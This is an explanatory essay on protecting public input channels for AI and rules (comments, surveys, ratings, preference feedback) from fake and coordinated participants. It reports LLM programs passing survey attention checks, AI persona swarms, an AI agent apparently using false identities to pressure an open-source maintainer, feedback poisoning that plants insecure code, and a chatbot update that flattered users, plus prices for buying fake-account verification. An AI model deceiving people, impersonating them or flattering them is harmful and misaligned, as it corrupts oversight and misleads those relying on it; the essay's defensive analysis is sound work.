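| Proposal | Comments received, by the website's count | Comments posted | Explanation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness land (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the researchers' own entry |
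| Federal research grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Probably inflated entries |
| Maintenance of one aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 | Unknown, though inflation seems likely |
| Protection of waterways | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency posts one copy of many identical letters |

The last row shows why a large gap does not prove inflation. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, Marcum and Haddad found that the two totals usually agreed closely, and the differences came mostly from comments that an agency was still reviewing or had chosen not to post.

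The question on the form also had a legitimate use, which was to let an organisation submit one document signed by thousands of members. A reader of the July article had audited files that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only among groups that were not established organisations. He warned that without bulk submissions, organisations would send their supporters to the website individually, which would take more of everyone's time and bury the detailed comments. He proposed accepting bulk files only from organisations that give a tax number.

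A count of comments is therefore not evidence of a proposal's support. It may include people who do not exist, and even an accurate count covers only those who chose to write. The research-grants proposal shows that opposition can be real even when the count is false. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analysed the text of roughly 51,000 posted comments and found that 94% opposed the proposal. Form letters made up only about 16% of all comments. These figures describe the people who commented, not the American public, but they are far more useful to an official than the total was.

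The statute on federal rule-making does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*), but politicians and lawyers still use the numbers. The first Trump administration argued that 4.3 million comments on a climate rule showed the rule's political significance, which mattered because courts can demand clearer authority from Congress for a rule of major importance. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Comments and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2021) objects that the same administration defended a rule on internet regulation that had attracted almost six times as many comments.

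Investigators later found that about 18 million of the 22 million comments on internet regulation sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 were fake. One college student had submitted millions of them, and marketing companies had impersonated millions of real people. This happened five years before ChatGPT was released, so AI did not create the problem, but it has made repeated wording, one of the easiest signs of fake comments, avoidable.

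### Survey respondents that pass the usual checks

An organisation that distrusts open comments may run a survey instead. Online surveys use attention checks to exclude bots and careless people, for instance by telling respondents to choose a particular answer. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood tested whether these checks still work. He built a program that answers surveys as an invented person with a particular age, background and opinions. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials.

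A few fabricated respondents can change the result of a close poll. In a poll of 1,500 people, a lead of one percentage point is 15 people, so adding 16 false respondents for the other side would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers, each costing about five cents, would have changed the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

This demonstration shows what a program can do, but does not measure how many respondents in real surveys are AI. It matters for public input into AI because organisers often recruit participants online and match them to the population by age, gender and region. Matching does not exclude a program that can claim to be a 70-year-old rural woman whenever the survey needs one, and may even help it get in. Organisers can reduce the risk by inviting people from a list of known residents instead of accepting volunteers.

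### Coordinated personas

An AI persona is an invented character that a language model maintains over time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, warn that one operator could soon run thousands of personas that plan together, join online communities and learn which messages work. Older bot networks posted the same text at the same times, so investigators looked for accounts that behaved alike. Personas can vary their wording, habits and supposed opinions, which would make this method less effective.

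Accounts must be at least six months old to rate Community Notes, but a fake persona could spend those months posting about football and then start rating. If one operator runs a thousand personas, their agreement about a note or a rule reflects only that operator's judgment, however varied they sound.

Schroeder and colleagues predict that these swarms are imminent but do not report a detected campaign. The cases they cite from real elections, such as faked recordings and invented news sites, show people using AI to make propaganda rather than thousands of personas acting together. They also cite evidence that earlier operations achieved little. In Russia's campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout.

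That record is less reassuring for oversight channels than for elections, because a fake comment on a proposed rule succeeds as soon as an official counts it, without having to persuade anyone as a fake persona on social media must persuade voters.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments under invented identities on a Reddit debating forum without telling its members. This showed that AI personas could take part in a real community, although researchers, not political operators, ran them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project.

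### AI also helps real people to speak

A rise in comments, or signs that AI wrote them, can have an innocent explanation. Official forms are long and full of jargon, and many people with a good case used to give up. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of Cabaldon's bill, notes that AI tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. It also describes Objector, a British service that searches planning applications for grounds to object and drafts the letter. A couple in Kent designed it after estimating that they had spent hundreds of hours on their own objection.

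Fraud depends on whether the named person exists and agreed to the message, which is a separate matter from who wrote it.

| | The named person agreed | The named person did not agree or does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the text | An ordinary comment or a form letter | A forgery |
| AI wrote the text | An assisted comment | A forgery |

Software that detects AI writing can at best help an official decide which row a comment belongs in. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) likewise treats computer-generated comments as a separate category. Opponents of Cabaldon's bill, which would have let agencies use detection tools, feared that officials could dismiss a real person's comment as machine-generated. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, added that telling genuine bulk comments from fraudulent ones might require intrusive checks on people who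 are entitled to comment under an alias. The bill became law in September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159*.

Even honest use of AI can mislead officials about how much evidence they have. CiviClick says its software asks supporters how an issue affects them and then tailors an email for each. The details may be true and useful, as when a landlord explains what a new boiler would cost. But if the software also rewords the campaign's own arguments a thousand times, a program that removes duplicates will keep all thousand versions, and many people will seem to have thought of the same argument independently. Officials can avoid this error if they group comments by claim and look for facts that only one person could have supplied.

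The number of public comments on proposed rules was growing before AI could write a convincing letter. Marcum and Paine found that regulations.gov published about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Much of the volume comes from a small number of proposals that attracted very large campaigns.

Complaints about banks and lenders may be a more recent example of AI giving people a voice. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had increased fivefold by September 2026. The article cites the researcher Chris Schmitz, who attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI and not to fraud. That is plausible, but the article is weak evidence for it because it gives no starting date for the comparison and no breakdown of the bureau's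 data. Checking random samples of complaints from before and after the rise could test the explanation. The proportion of justified complaints should have stayed about the same if AI mainly helped people with good cases, but fallen if many of the new complaints were invented.

Making it easier to complain also changes what a pattern of reports means. If Polish speakers in the invented town with the benefits chatbot were half as likely as other users to report a fault because the form was in English, an AI translator could double their reports without the chatbot getting any worse. The new figures would be more accurate, but an official who saw only the sudden increase might suspect a coordinated campaign.

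## Deciding who is counted and how inputs are combined

When an operator cannot tell from a complaint's text whether a real person sent it, the operator can check the sender, invite participants by lot, or combine answers in a way that gives false ones less influence. All of these methods can silence honest people as well as attackers.

### Why somebody has to certify identities

Douceur's 2002 proof about Sybil attacks concerns computers in a network, but it also applies to a website whose operator sees only accounts. Without a trusted authority, the operator can either test each newcomer directly or rely on existing members to vouch for them.

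A direct test must require a task that one participant could not do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten people. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If newcomers can take it whenever they like, an attacker who solves one puzzle a minute can open 480 accounts in an eight-hour day.

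Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a site admits anyone whom three members vouch for, three dishonest members can admit as many false accounts as they like. An attacker without accomplices can pose as a different newcomer to each group of three honest members, if the groups check newcomers at different times. 300 honest members could then vouch for 100 false identities.

Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to verify identities, an operator could stop people from posing as several participants only if participants had nearly equal resources, everyone was tested at the same time, and more people vouched for each newcomer than there were dishonest participants. He thought a large system could not meet these conditions. A small system can come closer by holding a "pseudonym party", where people gather in person at a set time and each receives one credential. Because nobody can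 be in two places at once, this might work for the residents of a town, but it is unlikely to work for the users of a global chatbot.

Most operators rely on an authority without calling it one. A site that asks for a phone number, for example, trusts phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Douceur warned that an unrelated change in the outside system can undermine a check of this kind. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that he offered no method by which an authority could make sure that each participant gets exactly one identity. The usual checks solve this problem only partly:

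| Check | What an attacker needs for one more account | What the operator learns | Honest people it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | A verification code, often for less than a dollar | A number that other sites may also hold | People without a phone of their own |
| Identity document | A stolen, forged or borrowed document | The person's legal identity | People without papers, and those who need anonymity |
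| Personhood credential | Another person willing to enrol or lend a credential | Only that the holder is a person, if the system works as designed | People whom no issuer reaches |
| Reputation | Months of activity, or a bought account | A long record of behaviour | Newcomers |

### The price of passing a phone or identity check

Sellers openly offer verification codes for fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index, launched in December 2025, that tracks the price of these codes for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. A thousand fake accounts would therefore cost about $4,930 with Japanese phone numbers and $100 with British ones. If a channel accepts numbers from any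 country, attackers can buy the cheapest ones.

Some of these codes do not work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At the average American price, and without refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and less than $0.29 from the second. The difference comes largely from the type of number. Platforms can now recognise many virtual numbers, but a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

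One SIM card can also serve hundreds of platforms, which spreads its cost over many sales. For an operator who already owns the equipment, the relevant price is therefore the cost of one more identity. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines this cost for systems that demand some resource from each account. For this reason, the $3 a month that Selvam and colleagues assumed for a Community Notes account may be too high. The average price of one verification on X was about $0.10, though an account verified so cheaply might not survive the six-month wait before it can rate notes.

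Checking identity documents makes an attack harder, but the operator learns more than it needs to. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that AI can increasingly imitate the selfies and video calls used in these checks, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security firm DomainTools, found TikTok accounts advertised as having already passed China's real-name registration. About 850 million people also have no official identity document to show.

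### Proving personhood without giving a name

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials to limit false accounts while keeping people anonymous. An issuer, such as a government office or private organisation, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The person stores the credential on a phone or other device. When they join a website, the device proves that it holds a valid credential not yet used there. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website receives a pseudonym that works only on that site, so it cannot link the person's activity there to their activity elsewhere, even if it compares records with the issuer.

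A public vote on a model's rules could accept one ballot per credential without collecting names. The operator could also ban an abusive participant and prevent them from returning under a new pseudonym with the same credential.

However, the limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can take part online. Suppose a vote accepts credentials from five issuers. If 1,000 honest people use one credential each and 200 attackers use five each, the attackers cast half the votes although they are a sixth of the people. An organiser can avoid this by accepting only one issuer for a particular vote, but this excludes everyone that issuer does not serve.

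Cryptography can't stop people from lending their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect that if a service does not limit how often someone can use a credential, "authentication farms" will emerge, where people verify accounts and hand them to bots. Requiring holders to authenticate again from time to time would make lending less convenient. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the more general point that such a system's guarantees hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share the credentials and automated agents cannot generate them.

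#### The record of World ID

The best-known attempt to provide such proof is World ID, from Tools for Humanity. The company's co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, where two of the three corresponding authors on *Personhood credentials* worked. People enrol by letting a device called the Orb scan their irises. Close to 18 million people had done so by April 2026, according to MPost's *Introducing The New World ID*.

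By the company's count, at least 400,000 residents of São Paulo gave iris scans between November 2024 and February 2025. Many did so for the money. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) includes interviews with a woman who saw the scan as a chance to start investing in cryptocurrency, and her son, who shared that interest. EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises paying for biometric data because people may agree only out of need.

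Payment also creates a security problem, since a person who enrols for money may also rent out the resulting identity. In 2023 CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* relayed reports that people in China were buying scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30. The company replied that the main concern was the resale of verified World IDs, but those could also be used to distort a vote. Still, at $30 each, a thousand identities would cost $30,000, or 300 times as much as a thousand British phone verifications.

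World's trials in 2025 and 2026 were mostly commercial. *World ID cyfrowy dowód na potwierdzenie, że po drugiej stronie jest człowiek* (Forsal.pl) reports that Tinder tested World ID in Japan, where it gave verified users a badge and more prominent profiles, and then introduced the badge in the United States. Zoom and DocuSign also agreed to use the system, and in October 2026 World launched tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). These agreements and enrolment figures show demand, but not how many credentials are still held by the people who enrolled.

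Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places that had banned World or taken enforcement action against it. World argues that proof of personhood protects privacy, because platforms that have it need less intrusive monitoring. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* objects that the company promises to return control to individuals while seeking a very powerful position for itself. World's privacy argument is sound, but it only supports using such credentials and doesn't justify letting one company control them.

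In June 2026, after layoffs, the company announced that it would shrink its operations in most countries and charge applications for verifying users (Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*). A public consultation that relied on this issuer alone would then have to bear these fees, directly or indirectly, and residents might have nowhere nearby to enrol.

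### Reputation and the distrust of newcomers

An operator can also give more weight to accounts with a good record. This requires no identity documents, but newcomers must start with little influence, or an attacker could abandon an account with a bad record and open another. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Friedman and Resnick, who showed that distrusting newcomers is inefficient and that the alternative is a free pseudonym that its owner cannot replace. This distrust particularly damages fault reporting, because someone harmed by a chatbot may file only one report in their life.

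If members earn their reputation from one another's ratings, false accounts can rate each other highly. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is safe from this. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of who rates whom and applies the same rule to every account. An attacker can therefore copy the whole network using false accounts, and the copy of the most respected member will score as highly as the original.

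Asymmetric reputation functions can be safe from false accounts because they measure reputation from particular accounts that the operator already trusts. SybilRank spreads trust outward from known honest accounts along their social connections, so a large cluster of false accounts with few connections to honest people receives little trust. But this assumes that honest people are well connected to one another. A group of recent immigrants who mostly know each other might look like a false cluster. Schoenebeck and colleagues also found that attacks at the edge of the network defeat some of these methods.

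Reputation can also be bought. Sellers in the DomainTools survey offered TikTok accounts with 1,000 followers, and Google advertising accounts promoted as "high trust", for between £5 and €300.

### Inviting people by lot

In an open call, attackers decide how many false accounts take part. If 1,000 false accounts join 2,000 honest volunteers, they make up a third of the participants. Under random selection, the organiser draws names from a defined population, so an attacker can take part only if invited. If false accounts are 1% of that population, they receive about 1% of the invitations.

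Their share of the panel can be much larger, because honest people usually have other things to do. Suppose the organiser sends 10,000 invitations. About 100 reach false accounts, which always accept. The other 9,900 reach honest people, of whom 5% accept, or 495. The false share of the panel is then

100 / (100 + 495) = 16.8%.

In general, if f is the false share of the population, r the rate at which honest people accept, and every false account accepts, the false share of the panel is

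f / (f + (1 − f)r).

| Honest people who accept | False share of the panel, if 1% of the population is false |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 16.8% |
| 2% | 33.6% |
| 1% | 50.3% |

With a 2% response rate, the lottery is no better than the open call. With a 5% response rate, there are just enough false members to overturn a simple majority vote among people who are each right 60% of the time.

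Doubling the honest response rate from 5% to 10% helps about as much as removing half the false accounts from the population, which would reduce their share of the panel to 9.1%. Raising the response rate may well be easier. Organisers can send reminders, pay for people's time, offer childcare or translate the invitation, none of which requires finding a single false account. (Payment may also encourage people to create more false accounts before the next lottery.)

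A low response rate distorts the panel even when everyone is honest. Suppose that 20% of the population feels strongly about an AI system, and that 15% of these people accept an invitation to join the panel, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. The overall response rate is 5%, but people with strong feelings fill 60% of the places. Organisers often correct for age, gender or region, but this does not help if people with strong feelings have the same mix of ages, genders and regions as everyone else.

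The list from which the organiser draws names matters just as much. Suppose a service has 99,000 honest accounts and 1,000 false ones, and an attacker registers another 9,000 before the draw. False accounts are then about 9% of the list, but if all of them respond to invitations and only 5% of honest users do, they take two thirds of the panel. A list of residents that a town keeps for other purposes is harder to inflate. However, it may omit recent arrivals and undocumented residents, whom an AI system used for housing or benefits may affect more than most.

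A randomly selected panel can show what a population wants, but it is likely to miss rare faults. If one user in 10,000 has seen a chatbot give a dangerous answer, a random panel of 500 will include nobody who has seen it about 95% of the time. An organiser who uses a panel to set priorities should therefore also let anyone report a fault.

### Means, medians and majorities

Once people are in, the aggregation rule determines how far a few of them can move the result. Suppose 90 people give a chatbot's answer a score of 7 out of 10, and 10 saboteurs give it 0. The mean, or ordinary average, is

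(90 × 7 + 10 × 0) / 100 = 6.3.

The median, the middle score when all scores are listed in order, is still 7. It would stay at 7 with 49 saboteurs among 100 people, but fall to 0 with 51.

The median does so well in this example because all the honest people agree. If the 90 honest scores are instead spread evenly from 4 to 9, both the mean and the median start at 6.5. Ten zeros reduce the mean to 5.85 and the median to 6, so the median does only a little better. It gives the least protection against manipulation when honest people disagree, which is also when a vote is easiest to swing.

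Taking the median of yes-or-no votes makes the result no harder for a bloc to overturn. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the median is 1 when more than half say yes and 0 when more than half say no, which is the same result as a majority vote.

The median also treats a saboteur's score the same as one from an honest person with an unusual experience. The ten zeros might come from blind users who found the answer useless because it relied on a picture. The mean would at least fall, but the median would stay at 7 and hide the problem, as a bridging rule also can. An operator who uses medians should look at the low scores separately, especially if they come with explanations.

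### When a voter gains by lying

Participants who don't want to do damage may also have a reason to misstate their opinions. Someone who thinks an answer deserves 4 and expects a mean of 7 can pull the result closer to 4 by rating it 0. This doesn't work with a median, because 4 and 0 are both below it and leave it unchanged. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do.

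The median is strategyproof only if each person has one ideal score and likes a result less the further it is from that score in either direction. In many decisions, such as choosing between chatbots with different strengths, the options can't be ordered along a single scale.

For such choices there is a general limit, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that meets these conditions:

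- It picks a single winner from the voters' rankings, without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.

Such a rule is either a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins, or it sometimes rewards a voter for lying.

In a hypothetical vote, 40 people prefer chatbot A, 40 prefer B and 21 prefer C. The chatbot with the most votes wins, and ties go to A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins the tie. But if one supporter of C who prefers B to A votes for B instead, B wins by 41 to 40. That voter used one genuine account and misrepresented only their favourite.

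The theorem shows only that lying sometimes works. The voter in the example had to know that A and B were level, which is another reason to hide running totals. The theorem also does not apply to a single choice between two options, where voting for the one you prefer is always best. Each vote on Chatbot Arena is such a choice, but the ranking can still be manipulated because, as Min and colleagues found, a dishonest vote between two models can help a third.

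Strategyproofness also protects against less than the word suggests. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, but an attacker with enough false accounts can still win it by voting sincerely with each one.

### Training on feedback that people may distort

The same conflict arises when a developer trains a model on people's preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who want different things from a model and misreport their preferences to get what they want.

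Suppose two labellers are judging two possible answers, and the first cares only about friendliness and the second only about accuracy. The numbers are from one of the paper's examples.

| | Friendliness | Accuracy | Total benefit to the two labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises total benefit chooses A if both labellers are honest. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike accuracy as much as the second likes it. Their stated opinions on accuracy then cancel out, and the method chooses B based on friendliness alone. This raises the first labeller's benefit from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.50 to 0.

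Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with one existing method, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The labeller does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

Complete protection against strategic lying can greatly reduce the benefit to the group. The paper shows that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one that never rewards lying) with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, or a tenth with ten labellers. The proof treats training as an election and uses a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method may have to follow one fixed labeller, whose wishes could be the opposite of everyone else's, or choose between two fixed options that could both be nearly worthless. Most real groups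 would do better than this worst case.

#### What the median method guarantees

The researchers therefore propose a method that almost removes the incentive to lie. For each labeller separately, it estimates how much weight they give to each feature of an answer and how uncertain that estimate is. It then takes the median weight for each feature across labellers. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, and the method picks the model behaviour with the highest worst-case score across them. The researchers call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLEs are the maximum likelihood estimates calculated in the first step.

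Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the most that one labeller can gain by lying is about

κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and κ a number that grows when those comparisons leave much of the model's possible behaviour untested. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The incentive to lie therefore becomes small but does not disappear.

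The cost in quality has two parts. Compared with the best possible model, the average benefit falls short by at most about

√(d/k) + κ′k√(d/n),

where κ′ measures how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first part arises because a median differs from an average, and it shrinks with more labellers. The second comes from uncertainty about each labeller, and it grows with their number. To halve both parts, a developer would need four times as many labellers and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as much data in total. (These are upper limits, so the real loss may be smaller.)

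The guarantee also needs strong assumptions. Labellers must judge answers by adding up known features, and the developer must be able to adjust each feature independently, but in practice a model that gives more detail will usually be less brief. Labellers also judge comparisons that somebody else has chosen, whereas the users in the MIT-led study of feedback poisoning wrote their own prompts.

The method also does not protect against Sybil attacks. It assumes that the labellers represent the population, and an attacker with more than half the labeller accounts controls every median.

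The median method may ignore a minority's needs even without an attack. Suppose 10 labellers out of 100 need answers that work with a screen reader, and the other 90 don't mind either way. The median weight on that feature is zero, so training ignores it, although meeting the need would harm nobody. Adding more labellers in the same proportion would not help. The method's guarantee of near-optimal quality relies on the median being close to the average, which is not the case here. A developer could use the median method for matters of taste and set a separate requirement for accessibility.

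### Detecting accounts that act together

When admission checks fail, an operator can look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, as X does for Community Notes. But it is hard to decide how much similarity should count as suspicious.

Suppose 100,000 people answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions, and each answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The chance that two particular people give identical answers is about one in a million. But there are about five billion pairs of people, so roughly 4,800 pairs will match by luck. An operator who treats every perfect match as proof of collusion will accuse thousands of innocent people.

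Honest people who share an experience give matching answers far more often. Suppose 3,000 of the participants are blind, the questions ask whether a chatbot's picture descriptions are useful, and each blind participant gives the group's usual answer 95% of the time. Any two of them will have about a 14% chance of agreeing on all 20 questions, which produces about 600,000 matching pairs. A statistical test would correctly show that these matches are not due to chance, but it could not distinguish a conspiracy from a bad product as the cause.

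Even a fairly accurate detector can accuse mostly honest people if attackers are rare. In this example, 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are coordinated, and the operator can choose between two settings:

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts flagged, out of 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 500 (50%) |
| Honest accounts flagged, out of 99,000 | 1,980 (2%) | 198 (0.2%) |
| Share of flagged accounts that are honest | 69% | 28% |

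More than two thirds of the people flagged by the sensitive setting are honest. It catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags only 2% of honest people, but honest people far outnumber attackers. The cautious setting avoids flagging most of these honest people but misses half the attackers. If 20,000 of the accounts were coordinated instead of 1,000, only 8% of those flagged by the sensitive setting would be honest. An operator therefore needs a rough estimate of how common attacks are to interpret a flag, perhaps from investigating a random sample of accounts by hand.

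The errors may also fall mainly on one group. If 1,200 of the 1,980 honest accounts flagged by the sensitive setting belong to the 3,000 blind participants, the detector excludes 40% of blind participants and less than 1% of everyone else, even though the overall error rate is still 2%. An operator can discover this only by measuring errors separately for groups whose members are likely to vote alike, which may require asking participants for personal information they would rather not give.

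Evidence that does not depend on the opinions people express is more useful. A hundred accounts opened within the same minute from one device are suspicious whatever views are posted from them. If the accounts were opened years apart, a hundred similar complaints may be worth reading closely. But people in a library or a disability centre may share a device, and an attacker can buy accounts of different ages.

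Because flags are often wrong, the operator can calculate the result with and without the flagged accounts before excluding anyone. If the result is the same, nobody needs to decide who was honest. If it changes, the operator can delay the decision while it contacts the accounts' owners or invites a new, randomly selected panel.

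## Governance conditions for relying on open participation

How strictly an operator should check participants depends on what their input can do. A fault report, which somebody can check before acting on it, should require less proof of identity than a rating that goes straight into training.

### Matching safeguards to power

The damage from a false input depends on how likely it is to take effect, how much harm it does each day and how long it takes to reverse. Identity checks and random selection reduce only the likelihood, and they exclude some honest people. An operator who verifies each input, or who can undo a decision within hours, can therefore let almost anyone take part.

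| Channel | Power | Worst plausible capture | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reports | Can start an investigation | A flood of false reports buries a real danger | Anonymous reports allowed; a check before action; a separate queue for urgent danger |
| User audits and red teaming | Can show that a fault recurs | A tester hides the cases where the model behaved well | Complete logs; a repeat test by someone else; legal protection for testers |
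| Ratings that trigger publication | Decide what the public sees | A small bloc removes accurate corrections before an election | Ratings from randomly chosen contributors; a fast appeal; recalculation without suspect accounts |
| Votes in a public ranking | Set a model's rank | A developer lifts its own model and customers rely on the result | Margins of error; provisional status for new scores; the ability to recount |
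| Preference feedback | Can change a model without anyone reading it | Ratings plant insecure code or reward flattery | A limit per person and subject; tests that ignore user approval; staged release; a saved earlier version |
| Consultations | Advise the people who write rules | Invented opposition weakens a rule | No decision by headcount; contact with a sample of senders; a reasoned reply |

By this standard, the European Union asks too much of people who complain about AI. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which covers systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, requires complainants to give their names and contact details, even though a complaint can at most start an inquiry. The Commission says it needs these details to assess and handle complaints properly. But its whistleblower tool, for people with a professional connection to AI companies, accepts anonymous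 reports. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that officials can send anonymous whistleblowers follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

A user who can supply the exact prompt that caused a fault could also report it anonymously. Allowing anonymous complaints would probably bring in more junk. A formal case may eventually need a witness, but the Commission could ask for a name then instead of at the start.

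### Verification before action

American health officials showed in April 2021 how to act on reports before fully confirming them. After receiving six reports of a rare, dangerous blood clot from about 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, they recommended a pause. They examined the cases and looked for others, then lifted the pause ten days later with a new warning. Some people went unvaccinated in the meantime, but the pause was temporary and was based on medical details that experts could check. An AI developer could similarly switch off one feature while rerunning the prompts in a report.

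News organisations skipped this step when they repeated the inflated comment total for the research-grants proposal on regulations.gov.

Someone other than the developer also needs to be able to verify reported faults. If a company says it cannot reproduce a fault, the person who reported it has no way to tell whether the company is right. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to European leaders from The Future Society and other groups. The groups argue that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check them. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the office's new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

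### Delay, staged release and reversal

When open input changes a model, the developer can release the new version to a few users first. This limits the harm, but if the developer only waits for complaints, the protection is weaker than one might expect.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and an update makes it give a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000. One in 20 of the people affected reports it, and the company needs two days to confirm a report and withdraw the update.

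| | Released to everyone | Released to 1% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers per day | 100 | 1 |
| Average wait for the first report | About 5 hours | 20 days |
| Average number of dangerous answers up to the first report | 20 | 20 |
| Further dangerous answers before withdrawal | 200 | 2 |

About 20 people receive a dangerous answer before anyone reports one, whether the company releases the update all at once or in stages. A staged release helps after that first report, because fewer people receive dangerous answers while the company responds. A short trial can give false reassurance, since a one-week trial on 1% of conversations would end without any reports about 70% of the time. The company therefore has to search for faults itself during the trial.

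OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed a trial on a small group of users, but the company then had to withdraw it because it flattered users. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, calls the withdrawal a partial fix because the incentives that produced the flattery remain.

Reports of immediate danger need a quick response. A sensible default is to let urgent restrictions take effect at once but expire unless somebody confirms they are needed, and to test changes that loosen a safeguard before making them. Without the expiry date, false reports could disable a useful feature indefinitely.

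### Reviewers the developer does not control

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts that review bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they cannot justify the company having so much power over public speech. A practical weakness is that the company that sets up a review body also decides which questions to send it.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, offers a more independent model for disputes about content. Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform normally pays the fees if the user wins, and users pay little or nothing even if they lose. But the body's decisions aren't binding, so a platform may refuse to comply.

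Reviewers find it harder to be independent when their income depends on the companies they review, as Arena's does. This gives outsiders a reason to want Arena's rankings checked, though it doesn't prove that the rankings are biased.

Public bodies can have conflicting aims too. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports a call for a separate agency. This could make enforcement more independent of industrial policy, but a new agency with 36 evaluators would have the same trouble checking companies' claims.

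### Answers with reasons

Abiri proposes that institutions should have a duty to consider public input, respond to it, and either adopt it or justify departing from it.

American courts already require federal agencies to answer significant comments on proposed rules. The duty depends on a comment's content, so an agency needs to answer an argument only once even if a thousand people submit it, and it must also answer a single engineer's letter containing new data. This makes large numbers of comments more manageable. If 20,000 comments contain 40 distinct claims, and each claim takes two hours to answer, one official can answer them all in ten working days.

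Somebody first has to find the 40 claims, probably with software. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that any such system becomes a high-stakes filter, because its errors affect who gets heard. An official can check the filter by reading a random sample of the comments it set aside. If it sets aside 19,000 comments as repetitions and she reads 300 of them without finding a new claim, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 19,000 contain one. That still allows for up to 190 overlooked comments, so the check is good enough for common arguments but could miss a lone report of a dangerous fault.

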